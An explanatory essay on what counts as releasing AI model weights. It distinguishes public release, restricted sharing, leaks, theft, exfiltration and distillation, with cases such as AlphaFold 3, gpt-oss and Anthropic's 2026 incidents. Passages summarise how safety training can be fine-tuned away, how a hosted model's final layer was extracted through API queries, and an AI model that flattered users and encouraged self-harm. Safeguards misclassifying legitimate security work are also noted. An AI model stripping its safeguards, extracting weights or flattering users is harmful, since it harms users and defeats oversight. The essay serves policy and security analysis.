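# What Counts as Releasing AI Model Weights: Publication, Restricted Sharing, Leaks and Unconfirmed Transfers

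## Model weights and why their release has to be defined

An AI model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the code to run them has the model. Laws, company policies and forecasting questions therefore attach consequences to weights reaching someone other than the developer, and many of them call this "release". The word covers a company posting its weights for anyone to download, sharing them with a few partners under contract, or losing them to a thief. Companies also say they have "released" a model when they keep the weights on their own machines and let the public chat with it through a website.

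### What weights are

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very large webs of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has a numerical strength, called a weight. During training, the network processes an example, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to the error in the output, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the weights encode patterns from the examples. *What are Weights?*, a glossary entry from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), describes a trained model as essentially one configuration of billions of these values. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files. A copy works as well as the original, and copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice that a second copy exists.

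The weights are distinct from the code and data used to produce and run them. Inference code is the program that loads the weights and runs the model. Training code is the program that produced the weights, and training data are the examples it used, which for a large language model amount to trillions of small units of text called tokens. Someone who obtains the weights avoids the cost of training, which someone with only the training code and data would still have to pay. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts that cost at hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models.

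"Open source" is usually the wrong name for a model that the public can download. Meta's Llama models come with weights and inference code but no training code, and their licence is restrictive, so Bengio and colleagues class them as "open-weight". BLOOM, from the research collaboration BigScience, also comes with data and training code, but its licence still limits use.

With hosted access, the user never holds the model's weights. A person types a request into an app, or a program sends one through an application programming interface (API), and the developer's computers run the model and return only the answer. OpenAI even lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, which means training it further on their own examples, without giving them the weights. Someone who can alter a model therefore does not necessarily possess it.

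Developers use the word "released" both for models whose weights they have made available and for models whose weights they have not. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) refers to when the company "released Fable 5", a model whose weights its customers never received. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses the same verb for two models that anyone can download.

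### What a holder can do with a copy

In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, compared a model to a helper. He said some companies control every interaction a person has with the helper, while others let people take it home.

Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can run the model unsupervised, on their own hardware or on rented cloud machines. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration pointed out in its 2024 report on widely available weights that this suits hospitals and banks, which can use the model without showing the developer their data. It also prevents the developer from seeing how the model is used. Anthropic recently banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development,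 which it could do because the requests ran through a system it oversees. Nobody is in a position to do the same for a copy on a stranger's server.

The holder can also alter the model. Fine-tuning takes far less computing power and skill than training from scratch, and developers outside the original company have used it to adapt models to languages that the original training covered poorly. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights as less precise numbers, pruning deletes some of them, and merging combines several models into one.

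Anyone who holds the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and a holder can choose not to run them. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights, and further training can undo them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments on this. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed roughly a hundred examples to subvert a model's training. Zhan and colleagues stripped protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning interface, but doing so with public weights is far cheaper, and no developer can reverse the result. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, by searching for "abliterated", the term for a model altered so that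 it stops refusing. That count doesn't show how many people use the models, or for what.

Removing refusals does not by itself add knowledge that the model lacks. Before publishing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might and reported that the result stayed below the company's "High" thresholds for dangerous capability. Safeguards also sometimes block legitimate work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the safeguards on leading hosted models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

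Lastly, a holder can pass the copy on. The French company Mistral AI distributed its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users' computers send pieces of a file to one another, so no single party can stop the distribution.

### Why a public copy cannot be recalled

One company's decision is enough to withdraw a model that it hosts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model hosted by OpenAI. Outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. In a larger case, on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive and switched off Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for every customer. The company had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July,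 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

OpenAI has no equivalent switch for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. The company acknowledged in the model card that it can neither add protections nor revoke access once determined attackers have the weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) calls publishing weights irreversible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks cross borders irreversibly.

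Even if not every copy of released weights can be recalled, copies can be made scarcer. Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues judge to be a significant barrier to casual misusers, though a motivated person can still find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. According to NTIA, legal demands are more effective for the largest models, because they tend to run in commercial data centres, than for a small model that fits on a laptop. Released copies are also hard to repair. A company that hosts a model for its users can correct a fault for all of them at once, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people install it.

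If only one known recipient has a copy, the developer can ask them to delete it, and a court might order them to, although neither can easily check that no duplicate remains. How far a transfer can be reversed depends largely on whether anyone can still list everyone who has a copy.

### One copy and three answers

Suppose a developer gives a partner company a full copy of its newest model's weights, under a contract that forbids passing them on. An employee of the partner copies the files to a drive and gives it to a friend. A week later, a newspaper citing one unnamed source reports that the weights have leaked. The developer declines to comment. Do the weights count as released?

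A regulator's answer depends on the rule in force. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department's June directive required a licence to export Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, and treated mere use of the hosted models as an export. An official applying that reasoning would consider the friend's nationality. Handing the drive to a foreigner would be an export even if both people stayed in Ohio, but handing it to an American would not. An official administering a rule about *widely available* weights, the category in the 2024 US report, would conclude that giving the drive to one friend does not make the weights widely available. Both officials would want more evidence than a newspaper story before making a finding, and both may have powers to demand the partner's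 records.

The developer's security team would say yes, or that the word hardly matters. A copy is outside the systems that should hold it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights carry risks similar to those of published ones, possibly without any of the mitigations. The team most needs to know who the friend is, and it cannot wait for proof, because the friend may be copying the drive in the meantime. It also has little reason to dismiss the story. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), relaying a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that assessors put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of five levels on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Anthropic had conceded in August that its defences could not stop sophisticated insiders.

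For forecasters, what counts as a release depends on wording fixed in advance. In a forecasting question, people put probabilities on a future event, usually with a deadline, such as "Will the weights of model X be released before 1 January?" The platform or market that runs the question *resolves* it by declaring one outcome true under the resolution criteria, the written rules that came with the question. That declaration determines scores or payouts. Under a common rule, the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for Yes and 0 for No. For the same event, a forecaster who said 10 per cent is penalised 0.01 if the criteria lead to No and 0.81 if they lead to Yes.

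If the friend has the weights on a drive, the question resolves No under criteria that require a download page from the developer. It resolves Yes under criteria that accept a major newspaper's report that an outsider has the weights, and it may stay Yes even if the report is later discredited. If the criteria require the developer's confirmation and none comes, the question resolves No at the deadline, however many copies exist by then. If the criteria contain only the word "released", somebody has to guess what the question writer meant.

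### Four elements and a vocabulary

The regulator, the security team and the forecaster need not disagree about a single fact. They part ways because each role gives weight to different features of the event, and four features account for the differences:

- **Object:** what changed hands. The friend may have the full weights, or only some of the files.
- **Recipient:** who got it. One friend, a list of approved laboratories and the whole internet are different recipients.
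- **Permission:** whether the developer allowed it. The developer agreed to the partner's copy and never agreed to the friend's.
- **Proof:** how outsiders know. Here they have one unnamed source and a refusal to comment.

Kapoor and colleagues had already separated object from recipient by asking who can access the model, the data and the code, each considered separately. They had less need of the other two elements, permission and proof, because a developer that publishes its own weights supplies both. When copies move through partners, employees or thieves, the transfer may lack permission, proof or both. The recipient element also has intermediate levels. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) places gated and researcher-only access between a closed API and fully open weights.

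"Release" on its own leaves all four elements open, so it needs a qualifier. "Transfer" is the neutral word.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Transfer | Any event by which someone other than the developer obtains a usable copy of the weights, with or without permission |
| Public release | A transfer in which the developer lets anyone download the weights, with or without licence terms |
| Restricted sharing | A permitted transfer to recipients whom the developer chooses or approves |
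| Hosted access | Use of a model through an app or interface while the weights stay with the developer or its host |
| Open-weight model | A model whose weights the public can download, whatever the licence and whether or not code and data are open |
| Leak | Weights becoming available to the public without the developer's permission |
| Theft | An unpermitted transfer to a particular party, who may keep the copy secret |
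| Exfiltration | The unpermitted copying of weights out of the systems that should hold them, by a person or by an AI system |
| Distillation | Training one model on another's outputs, which copies behaviour but not weights |
| Confirmed transfer | A transfer that a party to it acknowledges, that a competent authority formally attributes, or that tests on the copy prove |
| Credible but unverified transfer | A transfer that a source with access or a good record reports, without acknowledgement, attribution or tests |

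In these terms, the partner got its copy through restricted sharing. The employee's copying was exfiltration and the hand-over to the friend was theft, although nobody broke in and a headline writer would probably call it a leak. If the friend posts the files online, it becomes a leak, but still not a public release, because the developer never agreed to one. The newspaper's story describes at most a credible but unverified transfer, and only if the unnamed source was in a position to know.

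## What has to be transferred: full weights, parts, copies and imitations

Whether the friend with the drive has the model depends first on what is on the drive. The test is whether the recipient can run the model, or something close to it, without the developer. This works better than a list of file types, which would soon have gaps because engineers store and alter weights in so many ways.

### Copies that run

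A complete set of weights passes the test, even if the recipient hasn't run it yet. They may still have to rent hardware or write inference code, and the code can be harder to write if the model's design is secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 withheld even the model's size and architecture. But a capable thief could probably get the hardware and write the code, and neither requires the developer's help.

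The weights matter more than the product name. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of that document by the security blog ai.rud.is. The public can use Fable 5, which runs behind a broader set of screening programs, while only invited organisations can use Mythos 5. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights could run them without those programs and would then have Mythos 5 as well. A forecasting question that names only one of the products could therefore lead to a dispute over whether a transfer of the shared weights counts.

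During training, developers save copies of the weights at intervals, called checkpoints, so that a crash doesn't cost them the whole run. An early checkpoint can do very little. A checkpoint from the end of the main training run is much more valuable, even if the developer hasn't yet taught the model to hold a conversation or refuse harmful requests. It behaves very differently from the finished product, but it contains most of what the developer paid for, and someone who wants a model that doesn't refuse might prefer it. "Close to it" therefore can't just mean "behaves like the product".

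A quantised copy holds the same weights with less precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at 4 bits. Carlini and colleagues point out that companies typically store large production models at 4 or 8 bits, so the quantised version may be the one that customers use. This weakens the argument that leaking a quantised copy doesn't leak the original because rounding changes the numbers and some of the model's answers. People were able to run the quantised copy of a Mistral model that leaked in 2024.

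Fine-tuned derivatives are harder to judge. It helps to separate two kinds of closeness, which Carlini and colleagues take from earlier research on model stealing. If f(p) is the original model's output on a prompt p and f̂(p) is the copy's, the copy has *fidelity* when f̂(p) ≈ f(p) for every valid prompt. It has *accuracy* when it performs as well as the original on a particular kind of task. Two models that each answer 90 of 100 exam questions correctly are equally accurate, but if they have no mistakes in common, they disagree on 20 questions.

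Fidelity is too strict a test for this purpose. If a thief fine-tunes a stolen model to answer requests that the developer wanted it to refuse, its answers to those requests will differ from the original's. It will then fail a fidelity test, although it is the copy a regulator would worry about most. Accuracy is a better test for derivatives, because if the altered model can still do most of what the original could, the recipient has something close to the original.

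Neither definition quantifies "most". A rule could require, for example, 90 per cent of the original's score on a named test, and some forecasting questions set their own cut-offs. The right cut-off depends on the rule's purpose. A security agency would care little that a derivative had lost the original's ability in French if it had kept the ability to break into computers.

### Files that need something else

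An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that changes how an existing model behaves. In one common design, the adapter stores the change to a large grid of weights as two thin grids, whose product the software adds to the original. A grid with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million weights. Two thin grids of 8,192 by 16 hold about 262,000 numbers between them, or 0.4 per cent as many. The adapter's small size makes it easy to send, but it does nothing without the base model. A developer can also subtract the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and send the difference. That file can be as large as the model itself, but it is useless until someone adds the base weights back.

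Whether an adapter amounts to a model therefore depends on what the recipient already has. An adapter for gpt-oss-120b gives anyone the adapted model, because anyone can download the base, but an adapter for GPT-5 is useless without GPT-5. A contractor who receives a difference file in March and a stolen copy of the base in June has the fine-tuned model from June, so the test has to cover everything the recipient holds, including files that arrived earlier.

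The test gives no clear answer for encrypted weights on a phone or laptop. Suppose a developer ships a model this way and locks the key inside the device's chip. The owner can run the model with no connection to the developer, so they pass a literal reading of the test. But they don't control the copy, as people who can run a model offline usually do, because they can't move it to another machine, fine-tune it or strip its safeguards.

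The simplest fix is to require that the recipient can run the model *on hardware of their own choosing*. The phone's owner then fails the test until somebody extracts the key, as does a thief who has copied encrypted files from a developer's servers but can't open them. If the thief obtains the key six months later, the transfer happens then, and a forecasting question with a deadline between the theft and that date should resolve No. Outsiders would have trouble learning when the files were copied or when the thief obtained the key.

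### One layer of a commercial model

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that a paying customer could obtain some of a hosted model's actual weights without breaking into anything. The language models they studied have this form:

f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

Here g is nearly the whole network. It turns the prompt p into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. W is the last layer, a grid of weights that turns the list into a score for every token the model could produce next. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

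With OpenAI's permission, the researchers used only API queries to recover W for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. They also learned the models' widths, 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never confirmed. The recovered layers closely matched the real ones, except that each was W multiplied by an unknown grid of numbers. The researchers proved that nobody can extract the exact W this way from models of the usual design. For two versions of the newer gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered only the width, which OpenAI confirmed to them but asked them not to publish. They did not extract the layer, which they estimated would cost about $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other. They then deleted their data, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

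Someone who has W but not g can't run the model, so W alone clearly fails the functional test. W is also a small part of the model. LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192, so its last layer contains about 262 million weights, or 0.4 per cent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer, and no immediate practical consequences of learning that layer.

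Still, this result makes it harder to draft a rule. A contract that forbids disclosing "any part of the weights" would cover ada's last layer, which cost $4 to extract. A minimum percentage would exclude that layer but create a different problem. Someone who had stolen everything except the last layer of LLaMA 65B would be missing only 0.4 per cent of the weights, and could probably train a replacement. It is better to apply the functional test to whatever the person holds than to count weights.

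Three months later, *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) described a way to copy commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Cohere without recovering any of their weights. Embedding models turn a text into a list of numbers that a search engine can compare with others. The researchers collected lists from the paid models and trained their own "thief" models, built from the existing language model BERT, to produce similar ones. They reported that the imitations were accurate and cheap, and they also trained a single imitation on both companies' outputs. This method is called distillation, though the paper describes it as stealing.

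### Distillation and the charge of theft

Distillation became a matter of international politics in February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI developers of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the developers had gone through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic said it had traced each campaign with high confidence from internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations, but it didn't publish the underlying records. None of the three developers had responded publicly when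 TechInformed covered the accusation. Just Security recounts that OpenAI had also told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

In September the US government also made this accusation. A joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), names the same three firms along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that the six firms have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the firms' development strategy. They say, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

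The agencies have sources that Anthropic lacks, which gives their agreement some weight, but some details in the advisory are inconsistent. They date DeepSeek's distillation for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of the models it distilled includes GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025.

Those who call distillation theft have a serious argument. A leading model is worth stealing because of what it can do, and Anthropic says that distillation gives a competitor those capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. The agencies similarly call DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The resulting model runs outside Anthropic's supervision, Anthropic expects it to lack the original's safeguards, and the competitor may publish its weights. Anthropic also seems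 to regard distillation and weight theft as partial substitutes. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic predicted in its August risk report that stealing weights will become more attractive as the company makes distillation harder.

This argument is weakest on how closely the imitation matches the original. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement on high-risk tasks such as coding. All three February campaigns collected well over that number. But a model can improve a great deal and still be far behind the one it learned from, so an attack can meet this standard without producing anything close to Claude.

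It is also hard to say whose model the imitator would have stolen. The agencies list a dozen models from four companies as DeepSeek's sources, and a system that has learned from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok is not a copy of any one of them. They also list gpt-oss-20b as a source for Moonshot, which had no need to steal that model's weights because OpenAI had already published them.

Anthropic calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and notes that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. American firms have also trained models on each other's output. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output in training, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. Anthropic objects to fake accounts, breached terms and the use of its outputs to build a rival. Those may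 be serious wrongs, but a company can commit all of them without access to Anthropic's weights.

The functional test alone doesn't fully settle the dispute. In principle, a distilled model could match its teacher, and its owner could then run something close to the original without the developer, even though none of the developer's files had been transferred. A rule about weights must therefore also require that the recipient's weights derive from the developer's, whether by copying, rounding or further training. Checkpoints, quantised copies and fine-tuned derivatives meet this condition, but a distilled model doesn't, because its maker worked only from the teacher's outputs.

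On that definition, distillation is not a transfer of weights, even when it is done through accounts opened dishonestly. Anthropic's February post is consistent with this, since it refers throughout to extracted capabilities and never mentions weights. Other sources use less careful wording. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists "exfiltration" among the tactics in the advisory, which many readers would take to mean that files had left Anthropic's servers. A forecasting question about whether a Chinese company will steal Claude's weights should not resolve Yes based on this advisory. A legislature that wants to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities may have good reason to cover distillation as well, but the law would have to say so explicitly, because a ban on transferring weights would not cover it.

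### Two incidents at Anthropic

In March and April 2026 Anthropic had two security failures that people described as leaks. One made a large amount of code public, and the other let outsiders use a restricted model. As far as anyone has reported, neither gave anyone the weights.

Nolan (2026) reported on 31 March, in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, that Anthropic had accidentally included the source code of Claude Code when it published the finished program on npm, a public site for sharing software. Claude Code is a tool that lets Claude write and edit software on a user's computer. The upload exposed about 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files. Copies appeared on GitHub within hours, according to TechSpot, so Anthropic had no realistic way of getting the code back. But Claude Code is a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and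 instructions. A competitor could study the code and build a similar harness, but would still need a model to use with it.

Anthropic's statement said that the incident had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials, but it didn't mention weights. The report that the weights had stayed safe came from Nolan, and the size of the upload supports it. TechSpot reports that the code came from a single 59.8-megabyte file. Even at 4 bits per weight, a file that size could hold only about 120 million weights, less than half the number in the last layer of LLaMA 65B.

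In the April incident, members of a private Discord channel gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Anthropic was then offering Mythos only to selected partners because it considered the model capable of dangerous cyberattacks. The group used the credentials of a member who worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI startup. They reportedly built simple websites with the model and launched no attacks. The group had only unauthorised access to the hosted model and no copy they could keep after that access ended, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the model had been "leaked".

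Anthropic's first statement didn't settle whether weights were involved. On 22 April the company told PYMNTS (*Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*) that it was investigating and had found no evidence of activity beyond its outside vendors or of any effect on its own systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August risk report said that contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and could reach Mythos Preview for about two weeks, but that nobody had taken model weights. The summary on ai.rud.is gives the same account. Neither source connects these contractors to the Discord group, although the month, the model and the route through a vendor all match.

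No outsider has confirmed Anthropic's denial, but it is plausible because an API key lets its holder send requests to a model and doesn't give access to the files where the weights are stored. Anthropic also says it contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the contractors had been running their own copy.

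## Public release and sharing with chosen recipients

A developer can give a usable copy of its weights to one laboratory or to everyone with an internet connection. Most cases are easy to place between those extremes. Harder cases include a download that requires an application, a file so large that few people could run it, and a model that its developer takes down the day after publishing it.

### What "widely available" means

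An executive order of October 2023 required the US Commerce Department to study dual-use foundation models with "widely available" weights. Dual-use foundation models are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously endanger security or public health. NTIA, which was given the study, found no agreed meaning for "widely available" and asked for public comment in February 2024. The first question in NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* is how to define the phrase. NTIA asked whether the definition should depend on how far the weights have spread, and suggested 10,000 entities, 1 million entities or open publication as possible thresholds. It also asked whether web apps, APIs, local hosting and models on users' own devices differ in their benefits and risks.

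Of those three lines, the numerical ones count recipients, while open publication describes something the developer did. A company that sends its weights to 10,000 universities under contract would cross the lowest numerical line without publishing anything. A student who posts a model that nobody downloads has published it without distributing it to anyone. Publication is also much easier to check, because anyone can try the download link. A count of recipients would have to come from the developer or the hosting site, and somebody would have to decide whether a university with 30,000 students is one entity.

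NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a model's weights as widely available if they "have been released openly to the public". The definition sets no numerical threshold. Users may download the weights from the internet or get them "through other mechanisms", which is broad enough to cover Mistral's use of BitTorrent. NTIA based its findings largely on public input, which it gathered through 332 comments and two public events.

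This definition is closer to a test of open publication than to a count of recipients, but it relies on the words "released" and "openly", whose meanings are in dispute. NTIA gives an example of partial access in which vetted researchers can have the weights but the general public can't. It also counts intermediate checkpoints and fine-tuned versions as model weights, and notes that a company can publish a base model while keeping a product built from it closed. In that case only the base model's weights are widely available, even if the product has the same brand name.

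NTIA's wording doesn't settle what happens when anyone may apply for the weights and somebody at the company reads the applications.

### Open weights and open source

Whether people can get a copy of a model's weights is separate from what the licence lets them do with it. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0*, a scheme for comparing models, treats the two separately. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2, for example, was the permissive MIT licence with the added condition that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". Mistral's non-production licence is much stricter. According to IntuitionLabs, a company of any size needs a separate agreement before it can commercially supply a model covered by that licence.

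Neither condition stops anyone from downloading the files, so both releases count as public when deciding who has a copy. NTIA notes that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce, and a person who plans to misuse a model is unlikely to be deterred by the branding clause.

"Open source" is a stricter label. The Open Source Initiative, which has long set the standard for the term in software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. The licence must let people use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also provide "sufficiently detailed" information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, which is sometimes possible without sharing the data itself. This is slightly less demanding than TIME's account, which said that companies must share the data and code used to train a model as well as the model itself,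 so Meta's Llama models don't qualify. PBS likewise describes training data as a key element.

These requirements matter to someone who wants to check how a model was made or build a business on it, but much less to someone who wants to remove its safeguards, who needs only the weights and a way to run them. In principle, a developer could give a single customer everything the Open Source Initiative requires, under an open licence, without posting any of it online. The customer would have an open-source model that the public couldn't yet download. A law about the spread of weights that applied only to "open source" models would miss most of the models it was meant to cover.

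### Degrees of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), by Hugging Face researcher Irene Solaiman, places release options on a scale from fully closed through staged release, hosted access, API access and downloadable weights to fully open. NTIA cited the paper for the idea that openness comes in degrees.

Staged release is hard to place on such a scale because access changes over time. OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, the smallest in February and the largest in November. Before November, OpenAI shared the largest version with selected research partners under agreement, while the public could download only smaller ones. Whether GPT-2 had been released could therefore depend on which size was meant.

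In a later talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, Solaiman distinguished systems that are available from those that people can use. Llama 3 405B, a very large Meta model, is open to download but too expensive for many people to work with. The cost excludes some researchers and some people who would do harm. A chatbot with a simple interface can be more useful than model weights to a person without technical training.

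A model is public if anyone may download its weights, even if only a data centre can run it. The cost of running a model clearly affects how dangerous its publication is, but it is a poor test of whether publication has happened, because the answer would change with the price of hardware. Anyone who can't afford the machines can also rent them, or pay a company that has downloaded the weights. *Open-weight models*, a collection by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match leading systems within about a year.

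### AlphaFold 3 and the approval form

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. When Google DeepMind put the code online in November 2024, The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) described a release of "both code and model parameters". The same day, in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, Goddard (2024) sent a university mailing list a headline calling the tool open source, but warned colleagues that they would need approval to get the weights.

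Applicants for the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* fill in a request form with their name, country, organisation and work email address. Google grants access at its sole discretion and aims to answer within two or three business days. Only non-commercial organisations qualify, including universities, charities, news organisations and government bodies. Recipients may share the weights inside their organisation under Google's terms, but not outside it. Each file of weights contains an identifier unique to the request, and Google keeps records of who downloaded what so that it can investigate violations.

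The terms for the code are looser. In April 2026 the form still listed the code as non-commercial, but by June Google DeepMind had put it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The weights remained available only on request and only from Google. People can also use the model for non-commercial work through a Google website, which handles a narrower range of molecules. Whether AlphaFold 3 is public therefore depends on whether one means the code, the hosted service or the weights.

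Google offers organisations the weights of AlphaGenome, another biological model, on a similar basis, according to its *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*. With an ordinary click-through licence, by contrast, the download starts once the user ticks a box to accept the terms, and nobody at the company decides whether that person should have the model.

Manual approval is a reasonable boundary between restricted sharing and public release. A reviewer can refuse an application before another copy exists. The developer also knows who it gave the weights to, so it can ask for the copies back or trace one that turns up online. Outsiders can check whether approval is required by trying to download the model. This boundary also fits how people talk about leaks. For example, a prediction market on whether AlphaFold 3's weights would leak makes sense only if sharing them with approved recipients hadn't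 already made them public.

But an application process may reject hardly anyone. Google's form asks for a public website confirming that the applicant's organisation exists, which can be a LinkedIn page. Outsiders can't see how many applications Google rejects. If it approves tens of thousands of scientists, its weights will have spread further than those of many models that anyone can download but few people want. The application process also does little to prevent copying after approval. Boston University directs users of its shared computing cluster to make their own requests for the weights, so a single institution can have many separate recipients, each of whom could pass on a file.

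Some classifications count a model's weights as open even when recipients need approval to get them. Epoch AI lists OPT-175B, a 2022 language model from Meta, as "Open weights (non-commercial)", although researchers had to apply to Meta for the weights. A forecaster who relied on that label would probably have to treat AlphaFold 3 as open too.

On balance, manual approval is the better dividing line between public release and restricted sharing, provided that staff assess applicants and can refuse them, so that the developer is choosing its recipients. A program that accepts everyone who fills in a form is a public release, just as it would be with a click-through licence. AlphaFold 3 counts as restricted on its published terms, unless it emerges that Google approves everyone. A law concerned with how many people could misuse a model might add a numerical limit like those that NTIA floated,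 so that a developer couldn't approve a huge number of people and still call the model restricted.

Companies also gained a similar tool before long, despite the restrictions on AlphaFold 3's weights. A consortium led by Mohammed AlQuraishi at Columbia University studied AlphaFold 3's code and built a reconstruction, OpenFold3, which it launched in October 2025. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* reports that companies can use it to develop drugs. The consortium trained its own weights, so launching OpenFold3 did not involve publishing or sharing Google's weights.

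### Holding, controlling and using a copy

Many permitted transfers involve no application form because the recipient is a business partner, a customer or a government. A person with a model on their own computer holds, controls and uses it, but commercial arrangements often divide these roles between several parties. Someone *holds* a copy if the files are on machines they run, *controls* it if they can move it, alter it or decide whether it runs, and *uses* it if they can get answers from it.

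Cloud hosting is the most common example of sharing weights with a chosen recipient. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, and those machines must load the weights to answer a request. Whether this counts as a transfer to the host depends on the arrangement. A developer might rent the machines, encrypt the weights and keep the keys, so that the host stores files it can't run elsewhere. If the host can load the model onto any of its own machines without the developer's help, it has a usable copy under a contract. Outsiders seldom see enough of these contracts or systems to know which arrangement applies.

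Hosts of open-weight models don't need such a contract. Epoch's records include tests of Kimi K2.5 hosted by Fireworks and GLM-4.7 hosted by Together, two companies that sell access to models made by others. The developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, had already published the weights, so any company with enough hardware could offer the same service within the licence terms.

Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, want to run the model on their own premises to keep their data in-house. A hospital might receive ordinary files that its engineers can copy and fine-tune, or a sealed machine that lets staff query the model but keeps the weights encrypted. The model runs "on site" in both cases, but only the ordinary files give the hospital a usable copy that it can move to other hardware.

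OpenAI also announced in January 2025 that it would deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, for use by scientists there and at two other national laboratories. Unless OpenAI kept the weights locked, this is restricted sharing, because a recipient it chose would have the weights and the public would not. If the model ran on a classified network with no outside connection, OpenAI could not monitor how people used it or switch it off remotely.

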